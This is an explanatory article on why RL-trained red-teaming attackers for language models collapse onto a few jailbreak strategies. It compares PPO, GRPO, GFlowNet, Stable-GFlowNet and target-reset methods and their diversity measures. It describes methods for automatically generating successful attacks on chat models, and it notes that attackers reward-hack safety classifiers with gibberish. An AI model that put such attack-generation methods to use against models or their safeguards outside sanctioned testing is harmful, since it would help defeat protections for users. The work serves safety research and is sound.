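A generator can train smoothly, reach a high success rate and still write nearly the same attack every time. The problem is most serious in red teaming, where developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave so that they can fix it. If the generator finds only one weakness, the developers will fix only that one.

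When the target is a language model, the training loop has an extra step, in which the target answers the attacker's prompt. A safety classifier scores the answer for harmful content, and this score is the reward. Training raises the average reward with the same methods as before, often PPO or GRPO. If the target samples its answers at random, the same prompt can get different rewards on different tries.

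A red-teaming attacker also has more freedom than a generator that rewrites existing text. A rewritten film review has to keep the meaning of the original, so a generator that respects this constraint must write something different for each review. Many red-teaming attackers have no original text to preserve, and some start from the same short instruction every time. Once they find a prompt that works, nothing in the task stops them from repeating it.

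### Why the highest average reward needs only one prompt

An attacker earns the highest average reward by always writing the highest-scoring prompt for each input. If it always starts from the same instruction, it has only one input, so a single prompt is enough to maximize its reward. Suppose four prompts work, one with a reward of 0.9 and three with 0.8. Using all four equally often averages 0.825, while using only the first averages 0.9. The best policy therefore drops the other three, unless a KL penalty is large enough to outweigh the 0.1 difference in reward.

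If the reward records only success or failure, many prompts may earn the same top score. An attacker with one reliable prompt scores the same as an attacker with a hundred. Which prompts training reinforces early on is a matter of chance, and the reward does nothing to bring the others back. Under GRPO, when a group consists of identical successful prompts, the reward does nothing to correct the repetition.

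In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker with PPO against a small chat model, then sampled 1,024 prompts from it. Averaged over three trials, 91.7% of the prompts succeeded, but the successful ones formed only three groups of similar meaning. This mode collapse came with a high reward, whereas the reward for Wong's collapsed text is unknown.

### How researchers measure variety

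Researchers use several measures of variety, which can disagree about the same attacker.

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How evenly the attacker spreads probability over the next token | It can rise when only the phrasing varies |
| Phrase overlap | Word sequences that prompts have in common | Prompts with no shared phrases may use the same strategy |
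| Embedding distance | Numerical representations of the prompts' meaning | It depends on prompt length and on the model that computes the representations |
| Number of clusters | Groups of successful prompts with similar representations | It depends on the similarity cut-off and on how many prompts succeed |
| Strategy labels | Broad types of approach, usually assigned by a program | Prompts of one type may be near copies or quite different |

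Differences in wording are the least reliable guide to how varied the attacks are. Ten lottery scams can each promise a different prize in different words and still use the same trick. In red teaming, a developer wants to know how many tricks the attacker has found.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked variety in wording and meaning in the same runs. The wording measure was the share of three-word phrases that two prompts for the same goal did not have in common. It began at 0.95, near its maximum, and stayed within 4% of that value throughout training. The measure of meaning was the average embedding distance between prompts for the same goal. In one run it fell from 0.211 to 0.109 during training, and by the end more than 80% of the attacker's prompts opened with the same four words. A shared opening barely changes the wording measure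 because it adds only a few common phrases to a long prompt.

A more even mix of strategy labels can also hide a loss of variety. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of strategy types became more even during training, but within each type the average distance between prompts for the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, so a text with twice the reward should appear twice as often. In the example with four working prompts, the attacker would write the best one 27% of the time and each of the others 24%.

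The usual training method for language models, called trajectory balance, minimises the loss

(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

for each sampled text y, where π(y) is its probability and R(y) is its reward, averaged over the target's answers. The loss is zero for every text only if π(y) = R(y)/Z. Here Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum, so the program learns an estimate of it along with the policy.

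Sampling strictly in proportion to reward is a problem in practice because useless prompts vastly outnumber useful ones. If four prompts have a reward of 0.8 and 10,000 others have a reward of 0.01, the attacker would choose a useless prompt 97% of the time. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharper target, the distribution that is also the best policy under a KL penalty. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, a reward of 0.8 multiplies a prompt's probability by a factor about 2,700 times as large as a reward of 0.01 does.

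In theory, a GFlowNet with this target and reinforcement learning with the matching penalty should therefore produce equally varied attackers, but in practice they learn differently. The GFlowNet loss is valid for any text, so the program can store successful prompts in a replay buffer and train on them again later. PPO is designed to learn from fresh samples of the current policy, so it can lose a strategy that the policy has stopped sampling.

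### What was unstable in GFlowNet training

Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the estimate of Z. If the policy is already correct but the estimate is a tenth of its true value, the expression inside the square is −2.3 for every text, so each update makes the sampled text more likely, whatever its reward. A baseline that is too low has the same effect in REINFORCE. In a separate test on generating molecules, training with this loss converged when the estimate started at 10 but not when it started at 0.

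Their system, Stable-GFlowNet, removes Z by comparing two texts at a time. The new loss is

[log (π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log (R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

If two prompts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the first should be four times as likely as the second, and checking this doesn't require the sum over all texts. Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same best policy as the old one. On average, the new loss's gradient compares each text's error with the average error of the other samples, much as the leave-one-out baseline does with rewards.

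The proof requires the policy to give every text some probability, and even a collapsed policy does. But the loss is an average over texts that the policy writes, so texts it has almost stopped writing have little effect on the loss. If two prompts are equally good and the attacker writes them 80% and 20% of the time, the average loss is 0.61. If it writes the second only once in a million tries, the average loss is about 0.0004, although the policy is much further from the target. The older loss has the same weakness once its estimate of Z has adapted to the collapsed policy. A replay buffer can help, but only with prompts that the attacker has already found.

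Kwon and colleagues also made two changes to deal with faults in the reward. The program ignores pairs of prompts whose rewards differ by less than a set amount, because such differences may come from randomness in the target's answers. It also rejects gibberish, which the safety classifier sometimes scores at 0.2 to 0.3. To do this, it takes the tokens in each prompt that are least likely under a reference language model and sets the reward to zero if their average log-probability is too low.

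The table gives the results for 1,024 prompts from each attacker, averaged over three trials. The attacker in the second row gets a novelty reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

| Training method | Successful prompts | Clusters of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

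The novelty reward reduced successes by more than half and added almost no variety. The original GFlowNet kept the success rate and produced more variety, but its roughly 960 successful prompts still formed only 18 clusters.

The gibberish filter contributed at least as much as the new loss. Without any check on fluency, the attacker exploited gibberish under both losses and found no successful attacks. When the researchers weighted the reward by the reference model's probabilities, the attacker found 14 clusters with the old loss and 20 with the new one. With the filter instead, it found 67 and 108. Ignoring small differences in reward raised the new loss's count to 121. Much of the GFlowNet objective's apparent failure was therefore due to the reward and a restrictive penalty.

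Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the extra variety was useful by training the target to refuse the prompts each attacker had found. After training on the original GFlowNet's prompts, the target still gave harmful answers to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, it gave harmful answers to only 0.03% of the original's prompts. This test depends less on the choice of clustering cut-off than a count of clusters does.

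### Changing the target and resetting the attacker

Yun and colleagues had already found that GFlowNet attackers settle on a few easy-to-find weaknesses. In the sample they print, all the prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet belong to one category of harm. Once an attacker has high-reward prompts, training does little to push it to explore regions where most attempts fail.

Their remedy regularly trains the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so those prompts stop earning rewards. It then resets the attacker to its starting model and empties the replay buffer. Each new attacker has to look for harder weaknesses because the target no longer has the easiest ones. A separate collection keeps the successful prompts from every round, so the reset doesn't lose what earlier attackers found. The final target learns from all of these prompts together, which makes it less likely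 than a GAN's discriminator to forget old attacks.

The researchers tested this with four target models and three seeds. They trained the target on each method's prompts, then measured how often it withstood attacks from a range of methods.

| Source of the prompts used to train the target | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
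| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

In a direct comparison, the new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new attacker's prompts. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but a few more successes by the ordinary GFlowNet could change that ratio greatly. The new method took only 6% more computation, and they report that training the other methods for longer did not fix their mode collapse.

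### When a reward for variety helps and when it fails

An apparently simpler remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tried this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker. Each of its 36,220 training inputs included a goal, a specific example of that goal and a suggested approach. A language model judged whether the target's answer met the goal.

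Training without a diversity reward raised the success rate on the training goals from 34% to 85%. The best trained attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to have more varied prompts, which seems to contradict the idea that greater success requires less variety.

The inputs may explain this, because an attacker that receives a different example and approach each time can produce varied prompts by following its instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues observed that their attacker often did so. The argument about maximising average reward applies to each input separately, so even a policy with one best output per input can look varied if the inputs differ enough.

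They then added a reward for prompts dissimilar to a fixed collection written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on new goals, and its successful prompts were more varied than the untrained model's. In another, which had been the best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. The second configuration used a different target and judge and trained for three epochs instead of one. Every result comes from a single run, so the collapse could be due to the settings or to chance.

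The reward design may also have contributed. The rewards for success and dissimilarity had equal weight, and the paper gives the reward for a successful attack as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. At 0.2, a modest gain in dissimilarity could be worth as much as a successful attack. Distance from a fixed collection is also an imperfect measure of variety, because an attacker can score well by writing the same unusual prompt every time.

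Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tried to preserve variety at the level of tokens. They trained three attackers with GRPO for 200 steps against the same fixed target. The first had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for spreading probability more evenly across the possible tokens at each of its first five positions, where they expected it to choose its strategy. For the third, they rescaled the updates to balance those that raised entropy against those that lowered it. They then sampled eight prompts for each test goal.

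| Measure | No control | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Successful prompts | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Phrase overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus reduced phrase overlap by more than a quarter, but it increased embedding distance only slightly and lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. The researchers read the prompts and found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface details of a narrow set of strategies. Balancing the updates did not change the dominant strategy. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.10 to 0.15 made entropy explode and the text incoherent.

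Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the narrowing, because it favours whichever strategy works reliably and adds nothing for trying another. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or giving the attacker different instructions during training, but did not test either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained the attacker and the target together, updating each in turn. An earlier team had reported that GRPO was unstable in this setting. They ran four versions of their method with three seeds each, and all 12 runs were stable, judging by how helpful the target remained on harmless requests. The attacks still became narrow, so stable optimisation doesn't protect against mode collapse.

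### Where the narrowing begins

Tava also measured how much variety the attackers lost in the three red-teaming runs described earlier. After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test goals, and Tava measured variety as the average embedding distance between prompts for the same goal. By the end of training, this distance had fallen by 37%, 39% and 37% in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of goals for which the first prompt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

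In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value within the first two updates before declining. Part of the final loss may reflect length, because the prompts grew during training and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length gives final values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

In the follow-up study, Tava compared three new runs to find the cause. In the first, the target kept learning to refuse successful attacks. In the second, the target was fixed. In the third, the target kept learning, but the attacker's learning rate was halved.

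| Run | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates | Successful prompts after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Learning target, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

The attacker's prompts lost variety even against a fixed target, so this failure doesn't require a changing opponent. Training the target too delayed the loss by about six updates. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, but partly because the attacker learned everything more slowly. After 12 updates, 16.3% of the attacker's prompts succeeded at the halved rate, compared with 50.0% at the ordinary rate.

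The narrowing appears to begin with the reward. From the first update on, successful prompts were 7% to 30% closer together than valid prompts overall. A prompt that most resembled an earlier success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that most resembled an earlier failure, and this advantage was the same with a fixed target. GRPO makes successful prompts more likely, so the next batch should contain more prompts similar to them.

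Tava did not test this last step directly, since none of the runs changed the reward or measured how an update altered the probability of particular prompts. Some of the evidence is weak. In the three earlier runs, strategy types that were overrepresented among the successes showed almost no consistent tendency to grow in the next batch (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Each new run used one seed, and the runs with the learning and fixed targets already differed by 0.16 in variety after two updates, when their settings were still the same. The final loss of variety is better established than its timing, because all the runs at the full learning rate ended with similar values.

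### Contrary evidence from self-play

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both attacker and defender, with the same parameters for both roles. According to Tava, they report diverse attacks, whereas some other studies in which the target also learns report narrow ones.

The results may be compatible. Tava trained the target for only about 12 optimisation steps per update, and acknowledges that more extensive training might have had a different effect. In self-play, by contrast, every change to the model can affect both roles. Yun and colleagues also obtained broader attacks by changing the target, but they reset the attacker each time, whereas Tava's attacker continued from the strategy it had already learned. A learning target may preserve variety only if it changes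 enough to make the old strategy fail and the attacker can still find a new one.

The reported variety didn't produce an especially robust defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues list results for defenders trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On a collection of human-written attacks, the original model gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time, the self-play defender 36.6%, and their own defender, trained against a narrow attacker of the same size, 25.7%. The methods differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that variety is unimportant.
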